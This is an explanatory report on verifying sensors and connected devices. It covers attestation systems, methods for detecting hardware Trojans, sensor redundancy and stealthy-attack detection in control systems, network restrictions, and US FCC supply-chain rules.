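By the time attestation reveals that malware has been recording from a microphone, the recordings may already have left the device. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes VERSA, a system that blocks a program from reading the sensor unless a trusted controller, such as the owner's phone or home gateway, has approved that program.

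The controller computes a one-time token from a secret key and the exact code of an approved program. VERSA checks that the code in the device's memory matches the token, then unlocks the sensor for one run. The program must run from start to finish without interruption. If anything interferes, the chip resets and erases its working memory. The program can also encrypt its output so that only the controller can read it. Malware that controls all the other software on the device cannot get the raw data.

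The team built VERSA into an open-source version of a common small microcontroller. VERSA and VRASED, which it depends on, together added about 14% to the processor's logic and 7% to its registers (small storage cells). Checking the code took 100 to 200 milliseconds for three sample programs. This overhead is modest for a thermometer or motion detector. A camera would need a different design because cameras usually copy frames into memory without involving the processor, and VERSA resets the chip if such copying happens during an approved run.

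VERSA does not check whether the approved program has bugs or hidden functions, so the owner still needs a code review. But the reviewer can concentrate on the short program that reads the sensor instead of the whole firmware. Warden and colleagues wanted the same benefit from their sealed machine learning sensor, but VERSA also allows updates, which the owner can refuse to approve.

### When the expected software is the problem

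The verifier needs a reference copy of the correct software, usually from the maker. If the maker's firmware contains a backdoor, the reference copy contains it too.

| Event | Result of a working attestation |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the firmware and leaves it in place | Fails |
| An intruder replaces the firmware and restores it before the check | Passes, unless the device records changes |
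| An intruder exploits a flaw without changing the stored program | Passes |
| Someone adds a malicious library before the maker signs the firmware, as with Keenadu | Passes |
| The maker includes a hidden remote-control program, as in Zbtlink's routers | Passes |
| The maker sends an unannounced update | Fails if the owner keeps an independent reference; passes if the maker supplies the reference |
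| Someone adds a diode to the microphone circuit | Passes |

Attestation is therefore much better at detecting tampering by outsiders than by the maker. It can help with an untrusted maker if an independent reviewer has examined the firmware and the owner uses that version as the reference. With attestation, buyers of the Useful Sensors person detector could have checked whether it ran the audited firmware. On devices that take updates, attestation could show when an update had made an audit out of date. In *CASU* (2022), the device installs new software only if the request carries a valid token. If the owner held the key for those tokens, the maker could not change the firmware without the owner's consent.

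These benefits depend on who holds the key and what the chip contains. A maker that installs the key at the factory can keep a copy and compute the right answer to any challenge. It could also build a device that runs one program but computes the digest from a clean copy of another. The answers would match those of an unaltered device, so sending more challenges would not reveal the deception. VRASED's proofs rule out this substitution only if the chip actually contains VRASED, and the buyer would have to take the maker's word for that or inspect the chip.

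Buying the TPM from a different company and letting the owner set its secrets, as in ESAU, helps because the sensor maker no longer knows them. However, a TPM only stores the measurements that the processor sends it. If the sensor maker wrote the first startup code, that code could report the hash of the approved firmware and then load something else. To prevent this, the startup code would have to come from someone the owner trusts, or be permanent and open to inspection.

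Attestation cannot show that a reading is true, even if the maker is honest and the chip is sound. VERSA protects data only once it is digital, and the smart-meter scheme authenticates numbers that the meter has already produced. The temperature sensor that Wang and colleagues fitted with a longer wire would pass attestation and attach a valid digest to a false temperature. A system that accepted authenticated readings without further checks would be easier to mislead than one that treated every reading as suspect.

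## What can testing and imaging the hardware prove?

An operator has to examine the hardware itself to find a longer wire or a swapped part. Most methods send signals into a device or measure what it gives off, which leaves the device intact but provides only indirect evidence about the circuit. The most direct method, photographing the chip's circuitry, destroys the chip.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Does the unit survive? | What the tester compares it with |
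|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Readings under known conditions | Low for a short test, days for a broad search | Yes | The correct reading |
| Power or electromagnetic fingerprint | Current the chip draws, or fields it gives off | Low | Yes | Usually a clean unit |
| Board impedance | How the board's power wiring responds at each frequency | Low | Yes | A trusted profile |
| X-ray | Shapes and positions of parts and wires | Moderate for a board, very high for transistors | Yes for a board, usually not for transistors | Design files or a clean unit |
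| Electron microscopy | Layout of the cells on the chip | 26 to 58 hours of imaging and computing per chip in one study, plus preparation | No | The chip's layout file |

### Functional testing

In a functional test, the tester gives the sensor a known input, such as a water bath at 40 °C, and checks the reading. Wang and colleagues point out that cost often limits manufacturers to basic checks like this. A sensor containing a Trojan passes unless the test happens to include the Trojan's trigger.

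Trying every value is as hopeless for finding a digital trigger in a chip as it is for one in firmware. A machine that tested a billion 64-bit values a second would take about 585 years to try them all.

A physical trigger is easier to search for. Suppose a tester exposes a thermometer to four types of signal (light, sound, ultrasound and radio waves) at 1,000 frequencies and 10 strengths, with five seconds for each combination. The 40,000 trials would take about 56 hours per unit, so one test bench would need almost four months to check 50 sensors.

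Five seconds per signal would be long enough for the timers in the SenTrojan implants, which typically needed about four seconds. But an attacker who expected this test could set the timer to a minute, and the search would then take 28 days per unit. If the trigger were two different signals in a fixed order, trying every pair would take about 500 years. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that varying the type, frequency and strength of the signal can expose some triggers but will miss those based on duration or a pattern.

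The search is more likely to succeed against their physical-effect design, which only changes the properties of ordinary parts. It has no timer, so the sensor's reading goes wrong as soon as a strong enough signal of the right frequency arrives. The buyer also doesn't have to decide whether the weakness is deliberate, because a microphone that picks up commands from ultrasound is unsafe either way.

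An operator can also block the trigger without knowing whether there is a Trojan. Wang and colleagues suggest metal casings against radio waves, opaque materials against lasers and foam against sound. Shielding works best when the trigger is a different kind of signal from the one the sensor measures. Foam over a hidden microphone need not affect a thermometer, but a microphone sealed against all sound or a camera sealed against all light could not do its job.

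### Power and electromagnetic fingerprints

A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field. A Trojan adds or alters circuitry, so it may change both the current and the field. A tester can record either signal while the chip performs a fixed task and use the recording as a fingerprint.

In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues described a way to use such fingerprints on a batch of chips:

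1. Record the fingerprints of a few chips.
2. Take those chips apart to confirm that they are clean.
3. Compare the other chips with the recordings, allowing for normal differences between chips.

The allowance in the last step can hide a small Trojan. The method also fails if the tester cannot confirm that the first few chips are clean, and the tester needs a layout to compare them with to do that.

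Fingerprints seem unlikely to reveal the stealthiest sensor Trojans. Lengthening a wire in one of Wang and colleagues' temperature sensors changed the sensor's power consumption by only 0.6%. They say that software can use electromagnetic measurements to separate clean circuits from those with added Trojan circuitry, but that this does not work on the physical-effect design because the signal barely changes.

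### Detection without a clean unit

Two studies from early 2026 look for a Trojan using only the suspect chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) assumes that the Trojan switches on during the measurement, so some recordings of the chip's electromagnetic emissions differ from the rest. The method turns each recording into an image that shows how its frequencies change over time. A neural network extracts features from the images, and a statistical model checks whether the recordings form one group or two.

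In tests on an encryption circuit with four different Trojans, recordings from the clean circuit formed one group. With a Trojan, a second group appeared, containing between 21% and 50% of the recordings.

The method treats a chip as "not suspicious" if fewer than 20% of the recordings look abnormal, but according to the paper, a triggered Trojan may appear in only 2–5% of them, so such a chip would pass. The researchers knew the triggers and used them often enough to reach the threshold, which a buyer could not do. A camera chip that works differently by day and by night might also produce two groups of recordings without any Trojan.

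Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels*, look for Trojans that are always on by analysing the same electromagnetic signal over shorter and longer stretches of time. In the clean circuit, the statistical pattern varied with the length of the stretch and from one run to the next. With a Trojan that constantly leaked the encryption key, the pattern stayed nearly the same. A second Trojan, which only oscillated, stood out over short stretches but faded over long ones.

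The buyer does not need to know the trigger in this case because the Trojan never switches off. However, the paper describes contrasting trends rather than a fixed limit that separates clean circuits from suspect ones. The researchers could tell which trend was suspicious because they also had the clean circuit. The method is also sensitive to noise and probe position.

Both studies used an encryption circuit on a reconfigurable chip. Neither examined an amplifier or filter, although Tahghigh and Salmani plan to test circuits that mix analog and digital parts. The results are a reason to continue the research, but they don't yet give a sensor buyer a usable test.

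### Board impedance

Impedance is a circuit's opposition to a changing current, and it varies with frequency. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains how a tester can use impedance to check a whole circuit board. The board's power network runs from the voltage regulator to the chips, and every component on it affects the impedance at particular frequencies. An added or replaced part may therefore change the board's impedance profile.

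*PDNPulse* (2022) describes a test on clean and altered versions of two boards, one custom-made and one a commercial Arduino Due. On the custom board, one alteration was a tiny extra microcontroller, which visibly changed the board's profile above 100 megahertz. The other was a single resistor that an attacker could use to monitor the chip's power consumption.

This check works even when the attack is inactive, so the tester doesn't have to find the trigger. Wang and colleagues think it could reveal the extra parts in their logic-rule design if the tester has a trusted profile of a clean board. They expect it to be much less reliable against the physical-effect design, and say a change in wire length alone may be difficult to detect.

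### Where a golden reference comes from

Most of these checks find differences, so they fail if the party that planted the Trojan also supplies the reference.

A buyer without a reference can compare several units. This can reveal a sensor that somebody altered during shipping, or one bad batch among several, but not a change that the designer or the foundry made to every unit.

Testers can check a device against its design files when they have no clean physical unit to compare it with. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) points out that some earlier methods that worked without a clean unit checked only the board's circuit or the chip's firmware, so they could not detect physical changes such as an extra connection between layers or a different board material. The owner of a white-label camera also rarely has the design files.

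No certificate fills this gap. In a 2023 study for a German government agency, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined a formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the whole supply chain.

### X-rays

An X-ray machine can show the tracks inside a circuit board and the wires inside a chip's package without opening either. It could therefore reveal an extra diode or a second chip, but the inspector still needs to know which parts belong there. An ordinary X-ray machine cannot show individual transistors.

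Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that three-dimensional X-ray imaging of a chip's circuits currently requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In 2024, researchers using the synchrotron at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of about four nanometres on a modern processor, but they imaged only a tiny piece cut from the chip. The method is impractical for checking a delivery of cameras.

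### Looking at every cell on a chip

An inspector usually has to remove material from a chip to expose its standard cells. This process, called delayering, destroys the chip. A scanning electron microscope then photographs the surface in thousands of small tiles, which software joins into one picture.

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four real chips. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, named by feature size, from 90 nanometres to the newer and denser 28 nanometres.

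To create differences between the chips and their layout files, the "red team" changed the files because it could not alter the finished chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Each chip then had four logic cells where its file showed only empty filler, and six cells of a different type than the file showed. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

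The "blue team" did not know where the changes were. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and aligned the picture with the layout. Software looked for added cells by searching the filler areas for vias, the small metal connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another that was supposed to be the same type.

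| Generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. The 517 false alarms were few enough for a person to check by hand. Dirt caused some of them, since a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

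This is strong evidence that a chip designer can check an outside foundry's work. The check is less useful to a sensor buyer, who doesn't have the layout file. A Trojan already in the design would also be in that file, so the check would miss it. The software also relies on digital cells that repeat thousands of times, whereas amplifiers and filters usually consist of custom-drawn parts.

### Cells that look identical

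Puschner and colleagues hoped that better images and software would improve the results on the newest chip. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to test this. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and averaged 50 examples of each type to remove noise. Their software then checked whether a cell fitted another type better than the one in the layout.

The new method found all the replaced cells in all four generations, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip fell from 343 to 91. But on the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

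But the red team had chosen its replacements at random. Dorschel and colleagues compared cell types of equal width and found pairs with different functions but identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre set of cells had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre sets had one each, and the 65-nanometre set had none, although some pairs came close. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a bit on unchanged and one that flips it. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish the cells in these pairs, because their vias are in the same places.

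A Trojan designed for Ibex, an open-source processor, shows the danger, though it was not manufactured. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. The Trojan needed no new wires and had no trigger, so a test that tried to use those privileges without permission would expose it.

Chip designers can avoid the problem by not using any of the look-alike cells. An attacker could still put one in, but it would replace a cell that looks different, so imaging could reveal the swap. Avoiding these cells made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. However, only the designer can make this change, and it must happen before manufacture.

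For existing chips, images that reveal dopants could tell some of these pairs apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect such imaging to be costly and difficult across a whole chip, and recommend it only where the need for assurance justifies the cost.

### How many units to open

If a foundry has altered the masks, opening one chip is enough to find the change, provided the inspector can recognise it. If only some units are altered, the inspector needs a random sample and should draw it from the delivered goods, not from units the maker selected.

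If 1% of a large delivery is altered and inspection always reveals an altered unit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units are all clean is 0.99^*n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the buyer must open that many units for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. At 36 hours each, the imaging alone would keep one microscope busy for about 15 months.

If the inspection caught only half of the altered units, the buyer would have to open 598. If the attacker had used cells that look identical to the originals, opening more units would not help.

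Sampling is even weaker against a targeted attack. If only one of 10,000 units is altered, opening 299 gives about a 3% chance of finding it. A hospital that fears tampering with a particular shipment should instead compare every unit in it using nondestructive methods.

### Hardware designed for inspection

The hardware designer Andrew Huang has worked on chips that owners can inspect without destroying them. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, and some chips are mounted with their bare backs facing up. In 2023 Huang showed that an infrared lamp and a slightly modified digital camera can photograph such a chip's circuitry through its back while it is still on the board. He calls the method IRIS, for "infra-red, in situ".

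The picture shows the large blocks of a chip but not individual transistors. Huang proposes combining it with electrical self-tests, which can reveal small faults that the camera misses. An attacker could add circuitry to fake the test results, but that circuitry should be large enough to appear in the picture.

The argument is reasonable for added circuits and weaker for altered ones. Becker and colleagues sabotaged a random number generator by altering its dopants, without adding any circuitry, and it still passed its self-test. A self-test would need to examine the generator's internal memory directly to have a good chance of exposing the values that the sabotage fixed. IRIS also doesn't work through an opaque plastic package, so sensor makers would have to choose suitable packages in advance.

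In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton University proposed a different approach for nuclear weapons inspections. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors might need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. The host country would worry that the measuring device was secretly recording the design, while the inspectors would worry that it had been rigged to identify a fake warhead as real.

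Kütt and Glaser built a prototype that measures gamma radiation and compares it with a stored template. It runs on the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its designers could not have foreseen this use, so the chip is unlikely to contain a backdoor for it. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary optical microscope.

An old date on the package doesn't prove that the chip is old, because somebody could put a new chip in an old-looking housing. Both sides would still need to open some of the processors and compare them with published photographs of the 6502. The template is also a golden reference, so both sides have to agree that it came from a genuine warhead.

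Makers of simple sensors could use a small, old processor such as the 6502. It would be fast enough for a cold-store thermometer, which takes few readings and does little arithmetic, but it is far too slow for a camera that runs a neural network. Even in the thermometer, someone would still have to check the amplifier, the filter and the length of the wire to the probe.

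## Can the rest of the system detect or tolerate false readings?

An operator who cannot inspect the amplifier in a thermometer can still plan for false temperatures by comparing the thermometer with other sensors, checking whether its readings are physically plausible, and restricting its network connections. Comparisons and plausibility checks use only the readings, so they apply equally whether the cause is altered firmware, edited records on the maker's server or an extra diode.

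### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose two thermometers in a cold store read 4 °C and 12 °C. At least one is wrong, but the operator can't tell which. A third thermometer shows which one, provided that only one of the three is wrong.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extended this reasoning to systems that change over time, such as a chemical plant or a power grid. In its model, the true state *x* changes by a known rule, *x(t+1) = Ax(t)*, and the sensors report *y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)*. The error *e* is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The operator needs to know only the maximum number of corrupted sensors, *s*, not which sensors are corrupted.

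An operator can recover a system's true state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the sensors would still determine that state after any 2*s* of them were removed (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013, *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*).

The number is 2*s* because the operator has to rule out every other explanation of the readings. Suppose two different states could each explain the same readings if *s* sensors were false. The two explanations together treat at most 2*s* sensors as false, so the readings from the remaining sensors must fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, their readings can't fit two different states, so only one explanation is possible.

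With five thermometers in the same room, the operator can remove any four and still measure the temperature. Five thermometers can therefore tolerate two false ones, and in general fewer than half the sensors can be false. If three of the five falsely report 12 °C, the false value has the majority.

Taking the middle of the five readings is enough in this simple case. If the honest thermometers read 3.8, 4.0 and 4.3 °C and the two false ones read 50 °C, the middle value is 4.3 °C. The attacker has moved the result, but only within the range of the honest readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) therefore guarantees exact recovery only for systems without noise.

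Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If even one of the five thermometers is accurate, a large enough false value produces a disagreement. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system originally acted on one of two angle sensors, and false readings caused by faults, not attacks, contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and switches the function off if they disagree too much, because comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is right.

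Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems in their model reach the maximum tolerance of just under half the sensors, but many real installations are among the exceptions. In a ward where each patient has one monitor, the other patients' readings give no information about a patient whose monitor is false, so even a ward with fifty monitors can't tolerate a single corrupted one. Working out the tolerance of a more complicated system can also be slow, because the straightforward method may have to examine every subset of the sensors, which for 20 sensors means about a million.

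### Five thermometers from one factory

The condition that fewer than half the sensors are corrupted is likely to hold only if the sensors can fail separately. If all five thermometers run the same firmware, one poisoned update corrupts them all. Their false readings may also agree, so comparing them would show nothing wrong.

Counting suppliers is more realistic. If three of the five thermometers come from one maker, its thermometers can outvote the other two. If two come from one maker, two from another and one from a third, no single maker has a majority. Different brand names do not guarantee this, as the cameras on AJCloud's platform show, and different makers may also buy the same sensor chip.

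Fawzi and colleagues point out that their model treats a corrupted communication link like a corrupted sensor. If five independent thermometers report through one gateway, whoever controls it can rewrite all five readings. Signed readings would prevent this if each thermometer held its own key.

Using several sensor products costs more than using one, because the operator has to buy, calibrate and update each of them. Products with different accuracy also disagree more in normal use, so the operator has to accept larger differences before raising an alarm. An attacker can then falsify readings by a larger amount without triggering the alarm.

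Using several suppliers also makes it more likely that at least one device in the building is compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given supplier, independently of the others. With one supplier, the attacker has a 5% chance of being able to falsify the temperature. With three thermometers from three suppliers, the attacker must compromise two suppliers, so that chance falls to about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one device is compromised rises to about 14%. This tradeoff makes sense for a cold store, where the main concern is false temperatures, but not for a boardroom, where it is hidden microphones.

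Even a minority of corrupted sensors can do harm if the program that combines the readings is not built to tolerate them. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 8 of 20 devices reversed the combined decision in up to 83% of attempts. The readings were noisy and the program was an ordinary trained classifier. If all 20 sensors had measured the same quantity exactly, a program built to tolerate corrupted sensors could have handled nine of them. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the program's decisions private, since the attacker learned from them.

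Wang and colleagues also propose defending against the Trojans they designed by comparing sensors while they are in use. This should work best between sensors that measure related things in different ways. A laser that triggers a Trojan in a thermometer is unlikely to affect the compressor's power meter, which shows whether the compressor is running.

### Checking a reading against a prediction

Many quantities have only one sensor. In that case, the operator can predict each reading and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported values. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of using the residual.

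A stateless test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. It catches sudden jumps but takes no account of earlier residuals, so it misses small errors that persist. A cumulative-sum test adds them up:

*S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)*

Here *r* is the residual and *δ* is an allowance slightly larger than the normal average error. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero.

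For a thermometer with an allowance of 0.05 degrees and a threshold of 1, a single glitch of 0.5 degrees adds 0.45 to the running sum, which falls back to zero over the following readings. A persistent error of 0.15 degrees adds 0.1 each time and sets off the alarm at the eleventh reading.

If a detector ignores a persistent error of 0.05 degrees and predicts that each reading will equal the last one, an attacker can raise the reported temperature by 0.05 degrees at every reading without ever causing an alarm. After 600 readings, which take ten minutes at one reading a second, the error is 30 degrees.

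The attacker can do this because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. Lowering the allowance slows the drift, but an allowance below the normal error would cause constant false alarms. A fixed upper limit would help, since a reading of 34 °C in a cold store is plainly suspicious. But an attacker who wants to spoil the food can make the thermometer keep reporting 4 °C while the room warms up, and a detector that compares each reading with the last will find nothing unusual.

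The analog Trojans differ in how easily they could exploit this weakness. Wang and colleagues' logic-rule design usually switches to a preset value, so the reading jumps, and either test could catch it. In their physical-effect design, the strength of the attacker's signal controls the size of the error. An attacker who strengthened the signal gradually could produce a slow drift, but keeping it to 0.05 degrees a step would require fine control from a distance.

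### Stealthy attacks on a water plant

Urbina and colleagues experimented on a room-sized water treatment plant with six stages, one of which adds acid whenever a sensor reports that the pH is too high. They made the sensor report a high pH, so the pump kept adding acid until the water became dangerously acidic. Both tests detected this. When they instead made the pump ignore the command to stop and falsely report that it had stopped, only the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. That test also easily detected several random attacks.

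These results provide little information about a skilled attacker, so Urbina and colleagues assumed one who knows the physical model, the test and its threshold, and who always stays just below that threshold. By definition, the test never detects this attacker, so they measured how far the attacker could push the system in a given time and how many false alarms the operator had to accept to limit the damage.

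Better physical models slowed the attack. Water below pH 5 damages the plant's membranes. Against the most detailed model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that level undetected, compared with less than three minutes against two simpler ones. The extra time might let a person intervene, but none of the models stopped the attacker from eventually pushing the pH below 5.

The approach worked better for a water tank, whose behaviour is easy to calculate. The level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, an attacker has to hide a rise of 0.3 metres by making the reported level climb more slowly than the water.

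In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the stateless test let the tank overflow unless its limit was so tight that it raised many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test could prevent a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, and for one tank it may be, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day, and an operator with 50 such sensors would face over 400. The US agency CISA and partners in six other countries warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

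Across the experiments, models that used the relationships between signals outperformed models that treated each signal alone. This is a form of redundancy, because the flow meters show how fast the tank's level should change even though they don't measure the level itself. The protection again depends on the attacker not also controlling the flow meters.

An attacker can also imitate the system's own noise, according to *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021). One countermeasure is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks that they appear in the readings. A replay of old readings would lack them. Larger variations are easier to detect but make control less precise, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. Watermarking would probably miss a Trojan that shifts the true signal by a steady amount, because the readings would still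 contain the variations.

Noise can also help the defender. A study listed on CPS-VO, an online research archive, used machine learning to identify individual sensors by the noise in their residuals, which serves as a fingerprint. It was more than 90% accurate on two water testbeds and also caught attacks designed to avoid setting off statistical detectors. An attacker who replaces the readings with calculated numbers is likely to get the noise wrong. A Trojan inside the sensor is harder to detect because it distorts a real signal, and if it was there when the operator recorded the fingerprint, the fingerprint includes its effects. The 2025 method that uses language models to check wearable-sensor data does not need a fingerprint, but convincing false data could still pass.

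### When a slow attack looks like ageing

Models lose accuracy as sensors wear and conditions change, a process called data drift. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and its partners, advises operators to distinguish drift from sabotage by speed, because gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones sabotage.

This rule is sensible for most intrusions, but it gives the wrong answer for the attack that best evades a cumulative-sum test. It is also risky because the guidance recommends retraining the model on the latest data, a common remedy for drift. After a slow attack, that would teach the model the false readings. Before retraining, the operator should check the drifting sensor against an independent instrument, such as a calibrated portable thermometer.

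The guidance also recommends hashes, digital signatures and a signed log that records where data came from and who changed it. These protect a reading after it enters the log, but they cannot show that it was true. They do make recovery much easier, because if an operator later discovers that one thermometer was compromised, the log shows which training data to delete. The agencies also suggest combining several models so that bad data affects only some of them. For sensor data, this helps only if the models use different sensors.

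### Restricting the network

A separate network segment blocks the route between a sensor and the operator's other machines, but the sensor can still send data to its maker.

An allow-list permits outgoing connections only to named destinations. It would have stopped the Contec monitors from sending patient data to a university's address, and is one way to follow Baines's advice to restrict Zbtlink routers. A separate firewall has to enforce the list, because a compromised router could ignore its own rules. The list also offers little protection against a maker whose cloud has to be on it, as with the Wansview camera. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

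If a device has its own SIM card, the traffic it sends over the cellular network bypasses the operator's firewall. Removing the card closes that route but also disables any remote service that relied on it. Some devices have a SIM soldered to the board or a second radio, so the operator should check for other connections.

Holding updates for review, as Ruter plans to do with its buses, stops a maker or an intruder from changing every device at once. The delay helps only if somebody examines the update, and a short trial may miss a backdoor that is slow to act, such as Keenadu. The delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

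| Measure | Spying | Disabling | Falsifying | Entering the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate segment | Does not stop the maker | Stops intruders elsewhere on the network | Stops intruders elsewhere on the network | Blocks most routes to other machines |
| Allow-list | Blocks unlisted destinations | Blocks commands from unlisted servers | Blocks commands from unlisted servers | Blocks control through unlisted servers |
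| No internet access, SIM removed | Blocks remote collection | Blocks remote commands, but not a date trigger | Blocks remote commands, but not a date trigger | Blocks remote control |
| Updates held for review | Blocks functions that arrive in an update, if the reviewer finds them | Same | Same | Same |

None of these measures corrects a reading that an analog Trojan has falsified. The attacker activates the Trojan with sound, light or radio waves, so a thermometer with no network connection is just as exposed. The false reading then reaches the AI model by the permitted route.

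CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of an industrial plant through one-way links, so that an AI system elsewhere can use the data without a connection back into the plant. This protects the plant from a compromised AI system, but a compromised sensor can still send false readings to the AI system.

### Limiting what a false reading can cause

The agencies also recommend that operators set safe limits for the equipment, log the AI system's inputs and outputs, and keep a person involved in critical decisions. They advise against using language models to make safety decisions in industrial plants. They want staff to know how to check an AI system's output with alternative sensors, including human senses. For example, a nurse can feel a patient's pulse, a check that no sensor maker can alter. A second sensor from the same maker would also follow the advice, but it would be a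 much weaker check.

The agencies recommend returning to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system's performance falls below a set threshold. That protects against a faulty model, but conventional automation may rely on the same false readings. The acid pump in the water plant ran on an on/off rule with no AI, and a false pH reading kept it running. A safer fallback would use a different sensor or a control that needs no sensor, such as a timer that limits how long the pump can run.

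## What do governments require when devices cannot be verified?

Governments have to decide which devices may go on sale, even though no test can prove that a camera has no hidden functions. Millions of buyers will not take precautions like the timer a water plant operator can put on an acid pump. The United States increasingly restricts devices by who made them or where, while the European Union mainly requires security features of every device, regardless of its maker.

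### The Covered List

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The laboratory tests for authorisation mainly measure radio emissions and do not look for hidden functions. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security, and it refuses new authorisations for anything on the list. It can add equipment to the list only after national security agencies issue a formal determination.

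The first entries, in 2021, named specific companies, including Huawei and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. In December 2025 the list began to cover whole categories of foreign products, regardless of manufacturer.

| Date | Measure | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Entry for foreign-made drones and their critical parts, and for equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel | New models |
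| 23 March 2026 | Entry for foreign-made consumer routers | New models |
| 26 June 2026 | Import rule for companies listed in 2024 or earlier | Imports of older, already authorised models |
| 28 July 2026 | Entries for foreign-made mobile robots and connected power inverters | New models |
| 13 October 2026 | Rule on digital parts from companies named on the list | New authorisations for many devices that contain such parts |

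The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists sensors and cameras as critical drone parts. An ordinary thermometer or indoor camera is not in any of the four categories, so the category entries do not stop its sale.

A listing has little effect on devices already in use. According to the law firm Steptoe, makers may generally keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using them. The FCC has also issued waivers so that makers can update the firmware of older models. This is sensible because unpatched routers are easy targets, but it leaves the maker's update channel open. The officials who asked for the drone listing had warned that a software update could disable drones at will.

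The June import rule goes further and bars imports of virtually all equipment from the companies it covers, including models that the FCC had approved before listing them, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). FDD is a Washington think tank that favours tighter restrictions. The rule does not apply to DJI, Autel or foreign routers, and it does not require anyone to remove equipment already installed.

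The October rule applies to "logic-bearing" parts. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), the definition covers digital parts that use timing signals of more than 9,000 pulses a second and excludes passive parts such as resistors and wiring. The rule therefore covers a camera's processor but not the longer wire that Wang and colleagues used to build a backdoor into a temperature sensor.

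The FCC first enforced this rule on 22 October, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with a chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency cited the chip's advertised ability to detect faces and called the products potential spyware. The legal ground was that HiSilicon made the chip. Many security cameras detect faces, so the feature is not evidence of a hidden function.

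Mondaq's *The FCC's Next Move On Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes an August proposal for new rules on white-label devices.

### Exemptions

A maker in one of the four categories can ask the Pentagon or, for some products, the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval". Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* lists what an applicant must submit: its owners and directors, a detailed parts list, the origin of the firmware, the company responsible for updates, and a plan with dates for moving manufacturing to the United States. The parts list and the information about updates would help an investigator, but the manufacturing plan does not show whether a device has a backdoor.

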